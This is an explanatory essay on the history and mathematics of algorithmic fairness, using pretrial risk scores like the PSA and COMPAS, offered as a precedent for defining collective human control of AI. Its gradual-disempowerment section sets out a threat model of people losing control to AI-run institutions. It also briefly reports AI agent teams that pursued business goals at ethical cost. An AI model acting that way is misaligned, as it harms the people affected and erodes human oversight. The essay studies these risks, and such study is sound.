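# How algorithmic fairness became a formal research field, and what that suggests for formalizing collective human control of AI

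## What was formalized, and why it is compared with human control of AI

Algorithmic fairness is a research field, mostly within computer science, that studies whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people, and groups of people, justly. Such predictions help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail before trial. Between about 2011 and 2020, researchers in the field turned that question into mathematical definitions, theorems, benchmarks and audits. Other researchers have since begun trying to define and measure whether people together keep control of a society that relies on artificial intelligence (AI). Their question is larger, but the work on fairness is a precedent for formalizing it.

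When police arrest someone in the United States, a judge usually decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. In Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey, Utah and many counties elsewhere, the judge may consult a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, an organization that helps courts adopt the score, explains that a public point system uses nine facts about a person's age, criminal history, current charge and past court appearances. It estimates the likelihood of a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the system from about 750,000 cases. The judge weighs the estimates along with everything else in the file and makes the decision. According to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, the PSA there produces two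 scores from 1 to 6 and a "violence flag", and the nine factors do not include race, ethnicity or geography.

APPR, which promotes the PSA, says the score predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups. There are also local checks. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) used 4,570 cases from one South Dakota county to model missed court dates and new arrests by race and by gender.

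A defendant could accept a good result on such a test and still object. She could say that the score counts her criminal record, and that police patrol her street more heavily than others. She could say that among people who stay out of trouble after release, those of her race get high scores more often. Or she could say that nobody should be jailed because of a prediction. A statistician with the court's records can check the complaint about high scores in an afternoon, but can't use any records to settle whether it is right to jail people because of a prediction.

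### Turning a goal into mathematics

Formalizing a social goal means replacing a phrase such as "fair treatment" with something that a person can check or a computer can carry out. This takes four choices. The first is the object to judge. For the PSA, that could be the scoring formula, the formula together with the release conditions that a county attaches to each score, or the whole practice of detention before trial. The second is a quantity to measure, such as the share of people who stayed out of trouble but had received a high score. The third is a condition that sets which values of that quantity are acceptable, such as requiring the share to be equal for Black and white defendants. The fourth is a procedure for making the system meet the condition, such as refitting the formula or changing the threshold for a high score.

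The choice of what to formalize is the easiest to overlook, because it is usually made before any mathematics starts. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions, describes how researchers usually replace the question of whether a policy is desirable with the simpler question of whether a model that predicts one outcome has certain properties. For example, researchers often reduce a court's options to "release" or "detain", which leaves out text-message reminders of court dates, money for transport and help with childcare. A formula that distributes detention evenly between groups can then meet a mathematical definition of fairness, whether or not detention was an acceptable option to begin with.

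*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) argues that formalization exposes choices that vague legal standards hide. The law is full of such standards, including the "best interests of the child". Their vagueness lets officials respond to the particular case and lets legislators pass laws whose details they could never agree on. A computer, however, needs explicit inputs, objectives, constraints and assumptions, so someone has to write the choices down, and other people can then criticize them.

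Pretrial scores show both the gain and the loss. Abebe and colleagues point out that the legal concern at a bail hearing is whether a defendant will flee or violently harm someone. Many scores predict a much broader set of outcomes, including missed court appointments, which can happen because someone has no car or mixed up the date. A score that groups these people with fugitives makes them look more dangerous than they are. The PSA partly answers this objection because it estimates violent arrests separately, but its estimate for missed court dates still includes both people who flee and people who miss the bus. Critics can identify the problem this precisely only because the predicted outcome is written down, whereas a judge's private sense of "risk" may contain the same confusion without anyone being able to check.

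### The prediction table

Nearly all the field's definitions use the same few terms. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "flagged as high risk" and "not flagged". It typically computes a score S that estimates the probability of some outcome, here a new arrest, and flags the person if S is at least a threshold c. D is 1 if the person is flagged and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the system must not discriminate. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, written P(Y = 1 | A = a), where the bar means "among people with".

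Take 1,000 people from one group, all of whom judges released, so that everyone's outcome is known. The numbers are invented.

| | Arrested again (Y = 1) | Not arrested again (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (D = 1) | 210 true positives | 140 false positives | 350 |
| Not flagged (D = 0) | 90 false negatives | 560 true negatives | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

It may seem odd to call an arrest a "positive". The convention, as *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains, is that the positive is whatever event motivates the assessment, however unwelcome. Dividing the cells by the totals gives the rates:

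| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of all people, the share arrested again | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Selection rate | Of all people, the share flagged | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |
| True positive rate | Of those arrested again, the share flagged | 210 / 300 | 70% |
| False negative rate | Of those arrested again, the share not flagged | 90 / 300 | 30% |
| False positive rate | Of those not arrested again, the share flagged | 140 / 700 | 20% |
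| Positive predictive value | Of those flagged, the share arrested again | 210 / 350 | 60% |
| False omission rate | Of those not flagged, the share arrested again | 90 / 650 | 14% |
| Accuracy | Of all people, the share classified correctly | 770 / 1,000 | 77% |

The important difference between the two measures is the denominator. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people not arrested again who had been flagged. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1), is the share of flagged people who were arrested again. The 140 people who were flagged but not arrested again make up 20% of everyone not arrested again and 40% of everyone flagged. Mitchell and colleagues associate rates that group people by what they went on to do with the standpoint of the people being judged. Rates that group people by the flag fit the standpoint of the decision-maker, who has only the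 prediction to go on.

Testing for group fairness means drawing up this table for each group and comparing a chosen rate. If the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 35% in another, harmless people in the second group are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless people but misses more of those whom police will arrest again. Which rate should be equal is a moral question, and it was the central issue in the field's best-known dispute, over a court score called COMPAS.

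Every number in the table is also a count of separate individuals. Mitchell and colleagues note that evaluations of this kind assume "no interference", meaning that a decision about one person doesn't affect the outcomes of others. The assumption fails in their example of a bank that refuses a loan to one member of a family, because another member may then struggle to repay hers. The assumption is a tolerable simplification for a court score, but it fits collective control much less well, because that problem is largely about how decisions affect one another.

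### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out that problem in the form that most later work takes up. It argues that the economy, culture and the state give people roughly what they want, though never reliably and not necessarily justly. It gives two reasons for this. The first is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems depend on people. Firms need workers, who also spend their wages on what firms sell. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of national output, and labor's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a government that abuses the population from which it draws its army risks soldiers refusing orders.

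AI could remove the second reason. If AI systems came to do most work better and more cheaply than people, firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not, and states would feel the same pressure from rival states. Tax revenue would come from the profits of automated firms, and automated police and armies would not refuse orders. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored their spirit would face weaker consequences. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial preview in "rentier states", which rely more on oil revenue than on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

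Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another shifts the burden. If wages collapsed and the state taxed automated firms to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living just when it had stopped depending on them. The researchers expect losses of influence in one system to spread to the others in this way until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes, which they consider an existential catastrophe. This could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

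This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. The historical record comes entirely from societies that needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society without this dependence. Even an oil state has human soldiers and clerks, so it shows only what happens when the dependence weakens, not what happens when it is gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while firms and states still need large numbers of people, much of the argument no longer applies. That objection affects how likely the outcome is, but it does not help anyone tell whether a society is heading toward it, which is the reason for wanting a definition and a measure.

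### Aligning a model and aligning a society

"Alignment" in AI research usually means getting a single system to do what its users or makers intend. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. A city might automate its permit office, tax collection and police dispatch, one contract at a time. Even if every product passes its tests and follows its instructions, residents could find ten years later that they have no official to argue with and that a strike would no longer stop anything, an outcome no one voted for. Testing each model again would not reveal the problem. To address such problems, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", the study of how human values and agency can survive within a whole civilization of interacting people, institutions and AI systems.

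*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the logical point that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that good behavior by the parts does not guarantee good behavior by the whole. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and co-authors on models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. Teams of these models met business goals more effectively than single models did but scored worse on the ethical criteria. The experiments he collects are suggestive at most, because they use different notions of alignment and, as he concedes, none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. They also concern groups of software agents, which are very different from a state or an economy.

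Fairness research had already pushed some alignment researchers in this direction. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observed that technical work mostly dealt with one person instructing one agent. They described biased court and policing algorithms as failures of "social value alignment", in which a technology departs from what a society wants of it. They credited the fairness community with pressing for this wider kind of alignment.

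The wider goal, though, is hard to specify in each of the four choices. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the object is a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future people live in, and humanity has no defined seat of authority where that capacity could be found. Nobody can run this capacity on old cases as they can a formula. The quantity is also unsettled. Kulveit and colleagues list candidate metrics but say that outside reference points are often lacking. A condition would have to state how much influence is enough, and for whom. The procedure is unclear because no office exists that could adjust a civilization the way a court can replace its risk score.

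### What one precedent can show

Fairness is still the most useful case to study. Its goal was as contested as control is now, and people with opposed views of justice all claimed the word. It also belongs to the same discipline, since a version of the disempowerment argument, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where fairness researchers also publish. The episode is recent enough that researchers can still ask its participants what they meant, and the written record is large. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the field's standard textbook, count thousands of related papers in the five years before they finished. Fairness was formalized quickly but without final agreement. They sort the statistical definitions into three families, judge that none is sufficient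 to establish that a system is fair, and call the field "far from settled".

A single case can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often formalization helps or harms a social goal. This case is also not a random draw, because goals that never became research fields leave no comparable record. It is geographically limited too; Barocas and colleagues warn that large parts of their book are specific to the United States.

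Fairness also had advantages that collective control lacks. Discrimination law had already named the protected attributes in employment, credit and housing. Courts and banks kept records of individual outcomes. Critics could usually put pressure on a particular employer, lender or agency, which Barocas and colleagues give as a reason to keep studying discrimination in individual decisions. Formalization's successes in fairness may therefore have depended on records and laws that do not exist for control. Failures that had nothing to do with missing records or laws give more reason to expect the same result for control.

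## How the research field formed, from the first papers to 2020

American psychologists worked out many of today's fairness definitions between 1966 and 1976, while studying school and employment tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had barred employers and federally funded institutions from discriminating by race, and critics soon asked whether standardized tests did so. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) compare that decade with the research on algorithms since 2011. They point out that a test and a predictive model have the same structure. In a model that scores defendants for risk, the facts about a defendant correspond to a test taker's answers, the risk score to the test score, and the threshold to the pass mark. Much of the mathematics therefore applies to both.

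### Fairness in testing, 1966 to 1976

Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first quantitative measure of test bias. Her method predicts college grades from test scores with a single line fitted to all students. If students from one group regularly earn better grades than the line predicts, the test is biased against them. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

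Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this approach was too simple. A test can pass Cleary's check and still produce different false positive and false negative rates in groups with different base rates. Thorndike also focused on how a test is used rather than on the test itself. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in every group. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another would do a job well. An employer who hires 40 people from the first group must hire 24 from the second, using a different pass mark if necessary.

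In the same year Richard Darlington put both ideas into a common form. He asked how strongly a fair test score S may correlate with group membership A, given how each of them correlates with later performance Y. Take a correlation of 0.2 between group and performance and 0.5 between score and performance. Four conditions then give four answers:

| Condition | Meaning | Correlation of group with score | Here |
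|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | Among people with equal scores, group has no remaining correlation with performance | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(S,Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | The score differs between groups as much as performance does | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third | Among people who perform equally well, group has no remaining correlation with the score | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(S,Y) | 0.1 |
| Darlington's fourth | Group has no correlation with the score | 0 | 0 |

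A test has only one correlation with group membership, so this test can meet at most one of the four conditions. The first three require the same correlation only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if performance has no correlation with group membership. Thorndike's condition is a compromise between the conditions before and after it, and Darlington warned that a compromise might satisfy nobody.

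Other definitions followed quickly. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that institutions should select the same share of the people who would succeed in each group, which means equal true positive rates. Computer scientists rediscovered this condition in 2016 and called it equality of opportunity. Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values, now called predictive parity. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, a condition now called equalized odds. They did not recommend it, because they thought only groups with equal base rates could meet it. Hutchinson and Mitchell find a mistake in that argument.

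### Why the testing debate faded

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. Research on quantitative definitions then seems to have stopped. By then researchers had several incompatible definitions and no technical way to choose among them, and some said openly that the choice depended on values. Darlington proposed that institutions state, as a number, how much predictive accuracy they would give up for a more diverse intake. Novick and Petersen argued that the definitions obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for helping disadvantaged people. They wanted to weigh the benefit of that help directly.

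Many people outside the profession had a different complaint. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, demanded one in 1974 for tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Choosing between two formulas for the pass mark would have met neither demand. In 2001, Cole and a co-author wrote that decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness, and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was.

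Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that the work died out as researchers concentrated on identifying fairness unambiguously and lost touch with the practical needs of politics and law. Their evidence is mostly what participants said, in Cole's case 25 years later, so it is better evidence of why the researchers thought the work ended than of what caused it to end.

One technique that did last is checking whether people of equal ability from different groups have the same chance of answering each question correctly. Test makers still review or drop questions that fail this check. They usually measure ability by the total score on the same test, so the check is easy to run with data they already control, but it can't detect a bias that affects every question equally.

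In 1981, without public debate, the United States Employment Service began a more ambitious reform, ranking test takers only against others of their own ethnic group. The practice, known as "race-norming", had become highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### From data mining to a conference

Computer scientists came to the problem separately and overlooked much of what the testing researchers had learned. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces earlier thinking about bias in computer systems to Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed an early computer system for a bank in the 1950s and described how computerization lets large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished biases that a computer system takes from society, biases that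 come from technical constraints, and biases that emerge only in use. This gave later researchers a vocabulary, but no procedure for finding bias in a database.

In 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed a measure of discrimination for data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of records. In *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining*, they took rules such as "refuse credit to applicants without savings" and measured how much more often a refusal follows when the rule also mentions a protected group. If a bank refuses 20% of all applicants without savings but 60% of foreign workers without savings, the ratio is 3. Once someone sets a limit for that ratio, a program can search for rules that exceed it. The paper also showed that deleting the protected attribute from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other facts, such as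 neighborhood, can reveal it.

In 2011 Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, which required a system to treat similar people similarly. The paper brought algorithmic fairness into theoretical computer science, where researchers state a goal as a condition and prove what can satisfy it. In December 2014 a small group of researchers organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) identifies this workshop series as the point where a research community began to take shape. The series gave people who had been publishing in separate fields a regular meeting and a common name.

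In 2016 the community gained a legal argument and a public controversy. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Solon Barocas, later a co-author of the field's textbook, and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, analyzed how data mining can discriminate and what American employment law could do about it. In May the news organization ProPublica reported racial differences in the errors of COMPAS, a score used in courts. The data behind the story were public, so any researcher could analyze them and join the debate.

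The workshop grew into a separate conference, FAT*, which first met in New York in February 2018. In one of its first papers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial facial analysis products and found that their accuracy differed by gender and skin tone. The organizers renamed the conference FAccT in 2020. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) counts 224 papers from its first four meetings, 186 of them full-length.

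Companies and universities also packaged the definitions as free software. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018, with ready-made datasets and visualization tools, and Microsoft presented a similar toolkit, Fairlearn, in 2020. An engineer could now compare error rates between groups with a few lines of code, without having read any of the debate over which rates matter. Birhane counts two forms of documentation, datasheets and model cards, among the field's most consequential products. Datasheets describe how a dataset was collected, and model cards record what a model is for and how well it works.

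### Why fairness became the organizing goal

The movement organized itself around differences between groups, though some people raised other objections to COMPAS, such as that no court should jail people for crimes they have not committed, or that defendants had no real way to challenge their scores. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) tries to explain this focus. He treats the movement as an "advocacy coalition", a political science term for people who join forces mainly because they share beliefs. Their shared belief was that technology should serve justice as well as profit. Narayanan thinks fairness became the way to act on that belief because it suited each part of the coalition for a different reason.

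Computer scientists were attracted to the problem because they could study it as a clean mathematical question, leaving out settings such as the courtroom or the welfare office. Legal scholars could apply a large body of discrimination law to new systems, and businesses already had reason to fear liability under that law. Lawyers would have had much less to contribute if the complaint had been that employers are bad at hiring in general.

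Journalists benefited from a strong moral intuition, because readers see at once what is wrong when a score makes more mistakes about Black defendants. The problem with a missing right of appeal takes longer to explain. Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality found that algorithms drew new attention to old injustices, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions.

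Narayanan's other two reasons are less flattering. One is that Americans have long been divided over redistribution, and a technical standard seemed to offer a way to avoid that argument, because it could be presented as enforcing existing law even where it required a judgment about who should get more. The other is that companies found fairness much less threatening than calls for systemic reform. They adopted it under names such as "responsible AI" and could often satisfy it with technical adjustments.

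Narayanan was a member of this community and co-wrote its textbook, an experience he describes as a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He admits he is generalizing broadly, and he offers no systematic evidence about anyone's motives. The result he wants to explain, that fairness between groups came to dominate, is easier to check.

The conference's papers support him. Laufer and colleagues classified all 224 by topic, allowing several topics per paper, and found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with accountability and 26% with transparency. Most of the fairness papers concerned differences in outcomes between groups, and few concerned fair procedures. The accountability papers mostly proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards and contained little about regulation or enforcement.

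The choice of data also fits Narayanan's point about tractability. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used Adult Income, 13 used COMPAS and 8 used German Credit. Pedreschi and his co-authors tested their method on German Credit's loan records in 2008. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original empirical data.

These figures are limited as evidence because a conference with "fairness" in its name attracts papers on fairness, and a scholar of due process may prefer to publish in a law review. Accountability also became more prominent every year from 2018 to 2021.

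Laufer and colleagues also sent a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, of whom 60 replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". So few replies are only weak evidence, but a community that mostly agrees about politics could easily mistake a contested value for a technical requirement. Respondents also complained that discussions assumed American values. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), a study of how far the conference depends on Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, proposes requiring authors to report which countries their participants come from. Respondents to the survey named many values the field should add, including agency and participation, which are closer to collective control than to equal error rates.

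### Why it outlasted the testing debate

Most of Narayanan's six conditions already held in the 1970s. The mathematics of test scores was tractable, the Civil Rights Act was new, and Black psychologists and the NAACP had made the moral case. Testing organizations could accept the research, and Cleary worked for one. Race-norming was a technical way to avoid a political dispute. The condition that fits least well is new attention to old problems, because in the 1970s the tests were themselves the old problem. The debate still ended after about ten years, so Narayanan's conditions may explain why researchers take up fairness, but they do not explain why a field lasts.

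The comparison also suggests that two of the conditions have long-term effects. One is the technical route around politics, which worked for race-norming for ten years until Congress banned the practice. Narayanan sees the same danger today and recalls that Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people recognized them as such. The other condition is low threat to companies, which may help predict which parts of a field survive. Test makers kept using the check on individual test questions, which they could run on their own data without changing whom anyone admitted.

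The two periods differ most clearly in their institutions. The testing debate took place largely within one profession, while the later field had its own conference and brought in lawyers, journalists, civil rights groups and corporate research teams. Machine learning also kept spreading into new kinds of decisions, giving researchers new systems to examine. We can't tell from two cases which of these mattered most. The later field is also only slightly older than the testing debate was when it stopped, although FAccT was still meeting in June 2026.

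The FAccT conference depends for much of its funding on the industry whose products it examines. The 2022 meeting cost $786,500, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), a report that the conference commissioned. Registration fees brought in $187,000 and sponsors gave $365,000, of which 71% came from companies. Fees alone would have fallen almost $200,000 short of covering essentials such as rooms and streaming. Sponsorship also helped pay for travel and accessibility grants, which made it easier for students and civil society groups to attend.

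The conference's rules gave sponsors no say over papers or speakers, and the steering committee could vote to reject a sponsor. In 2022 the committee rejected Google and Meta, yet the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt concede that such votes may single out whichever companies have recently been in the news.

Sponsorship is probably not the main channel of corporate influence. Microsoft gave only $5,000 in 2022 but listed 17 accepted papers at that year's meeting (Microsoft, 2022). Barocas and Hildebrandt found that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to frequent sponsors, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas was one of the seven, a conflict of interest that he and Hildebrandt acknowledge in their review. A ban on corporate donations would not remove any of these members from the committee.

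*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that such ties let companies use the conference to certify their own ethics. Its main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid university researchers to audit its product and specified what they would test. Four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked for Pymetrics. The audit found that the product met an American guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics has since advertised the product as "independently audited".

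The paper disclosed the funding and the limits of the audit, and Young and colleagues accept that other arrangements might have led to the same result. They worry that researchers would probably not have submitted a negative result. In medicine, reviews of many clinical trials show that company funding is associated with results that favor the company. The evidence for FAccT consists of individual cases, and some of them count against such a link. The conference published this criticism of itself, and in 2021 it published a paper on the dangers of large language models. Young and colleagues say Google had tried to censor that paper.

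## The main mathematical definitions of fairness

Imagine a tool that flags defendants whom police are likely to rearrest. The city's defendants belong to either Group A or Group B, each with 1,000 people. As in the earlier example, judges release everyone. Police then rearrest half of Group A and a fifth of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
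| Flagged and arrested again | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 200 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 40% | 10% |

An advocate for the tool can point out that, in both groups, a flag is right 60% of the time and the tool catches 60% of the people police later arrest. A member of Group A who was not later arrested can reply that people like her in Group A had a 40% chance of being flagged, compared with 10% in Group B. Both are reading the table correctly, but definitions of fairness differ over which rows must match across groups, and some need information that the table doesn't contain.

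In the formulas below, D is the flag, Y the outcome and S the score, as before. A is the protected attribute, and a and b are its values in the two groups.

### Demographic parity

The simplest condition is that the tool must flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

This tool fails the condition because its rates for the two groups are 50% and 20%. The moral idea is that belonging to a group should not change what a person can expect from a court, a bank or an employer. Checking the condition requires only a list of decisions and each person's group. An auditor doesn't have to wait to see who reoffends, or trust the police records of who did.

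Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. One is that an institution can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose the court flags 350 people in each group. In Group A, it picks 350 people whom police will arrest again. In Group B, it picks 350 at random, which flags about 70 of the 200 people whom police will arrest again and 280 of the 800 whom they won't. The flagging rates match, yet every wrongly flagged person belongs to Group B. A developer with few records from Group B may produce something close to this unintentionally.

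*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the strongest ones. A firm could even choose unqualified minority candidates on purpose and later cite their failure as a reason to stop hiring from that group.

The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. A tool that never made a mistake would flag exactly the 500 people in Group A and the 200 in Group B whom police later arrest. Hardt and colleagues think nobody could reasonably call such a tool discriminatory, since its predictions would match what happened. That argument depends on trusting the recorded outcome, but arrests partly reflect where police patrol.

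### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues propose comparing people who turned out the same way. Equalized odds requires

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

This means that the groups have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). The tool in the table meets the first requirement but not the second. Under this definition, a person's group may affect the decision only through the outcome the tool is trying to predict, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

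Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives institutions a reason to look for better information. If a tool is bad at recognizing harmless people in one group, normally only that group is harmed. Under equalized odds, the institution has to accept equally poor results for every group until its information improves.

Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 half of equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues have in mind decisions about loans and college places, where Y = 1 is the good outcome and D = 1 is the decision applicants want. The condition then means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If the table described scholarships and Y = 1 meant finishing a degree, equal opportunity would hold, because in each group 60% of the students who would graduate get a scholarship.

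The court tool also satisfies the literal definition of equal opportunity, but this guarantees that people who reoffend are equally likely to be flagged across groups. A flag wrongs the people who would not reoffend, and the condition that protects them is equal false positive rates. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) also calls that condition "equal opportunity". A report that a system "satisfies equal opportunity" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether a flag is a benefit or a burden.

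The choice of definition changes who gets a loan. Hardt and colleagues compared several definitions using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting people as in default if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days. With a single cutoff for everyone, among borrowers who would not default, Black borrowers qualified much less often than white or Asian borrowers. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity, which closes the gap by definition, produced cutoffs between those of the other two rules.

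Checking either condition requires data on everyone's outcome as well as their group, and few institutions have it. A bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

A tool can also satisfy equalized odds without being any good. A court would satisfy it by flagging every defendant, which makes both rates 100% in both groups, or by tossing a coin for each defendant.

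### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity suits a judge, who wants a flag to be equally good evidence whoever the defendant is:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

The tool meets this definition because police later arrest 60% of the flagged people in both groups. Testing for this definition requires only the outcomes of flagged people. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter version that also covers unflagged people. The tool fails that version because police later arrest 40% of the unflagged people in Group A and 10% in Group B.

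The tool can easily pass the ordinary version and still be unfair. Suppose it flags the same 500 people in Group A but only five in Group B, and police later arrest three of those five. A flag is still right 60% of the time in both groups, but the tool has flagged 200 of the 500 harmless people in Group A and only two of the 800 in Group B.

Calibration extends the idea to scores. Of the people who get a score of 30%, about 30% should have the outcome, in every group:

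P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Checking this definition requires scores, outcomes and group labels, with enough people at each score to estimate the share who had the outcome. If the court's tool gave every flagged file a score of 60% and every other file the same lower score, it would fail, because the rate among unflagged files is 40% in one group and 10% in the other, and no single score can match both.

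*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defends calibration with the example of a weather forecast. A year ahead, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecast could hardly have been better. But if she issues a warning whenever the chance is above 50%, she wrongly warns on both of the first city's dry days and on none of the second city's eight dry days. Nobody could have known in advance which of the first city's days would be dry, so the paper concludes that unequal error rates don't by themselves prove discrimination, even if that city's mayor complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's.

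The comparison to weather forecasting holds only to the extent that a group's base rate is like the weather. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that a group may repay fewer loans because past discrimination lowered its salaries. Someone who wants lenders to help correct that can endorse equalized odds because it departs from the calibrated forecast. The disagreement matters because, outside special cases, no tool can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ.

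Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that calibration alone gives little protection. A tool could score everyone in Group A at 50% and everyone in Group B at 20%, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated because they match each group's base rate. A court that flags everyone above 30% would flag all of Group A and nobody in Group B, based only on race.

### Individual fairness

Conditions on averages don't guarantee anything to any particular person. Dwork and colleagues instead require the institution to treat any two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency.

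To make it exact, Dwork and colleagues assume a distance d(i, j) between any two people i and j. It can run from 0, for people with no relevant difference, to 1, for people with nothing relevant in common. The tool may use chance, so let p(i) be the probability that it flags person i. The condition is

|p(i) − p(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. If two defendants are 0.1 apart and the tool flags one with a probability of 30%, it must flag the other with a probability between 20% and 40%. An ordinary cutoff usually breaks the rule, because the probability of a flag jumps from 0% just below the cutoff to 100% just above it.

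The condition requires a distance between every pair of people, but no outcomes or list of groups. For the 2,000 defendants in the table, that means 1,999,000 distances. No formula supplies them, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether a defendant with two old convictions is similar to one with a single recent conviction. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the distances or a civil rights organization to propose them, and they want the measure to be public and open to revision. They point out that institutions already use such measures, including credit scores and admissions formulas.

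Whoever sets the distances can settle a political question, such as whether affirmative action violates the definition, before the tool makes any decision. Dwork and colleagues describe a view of affirmative action in which the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest from other groups, even if their test scores are lower, because the scores miss talent that poor schooling left undeveloped. If the distances were based on raw scores, the same admissions would count as unfair.

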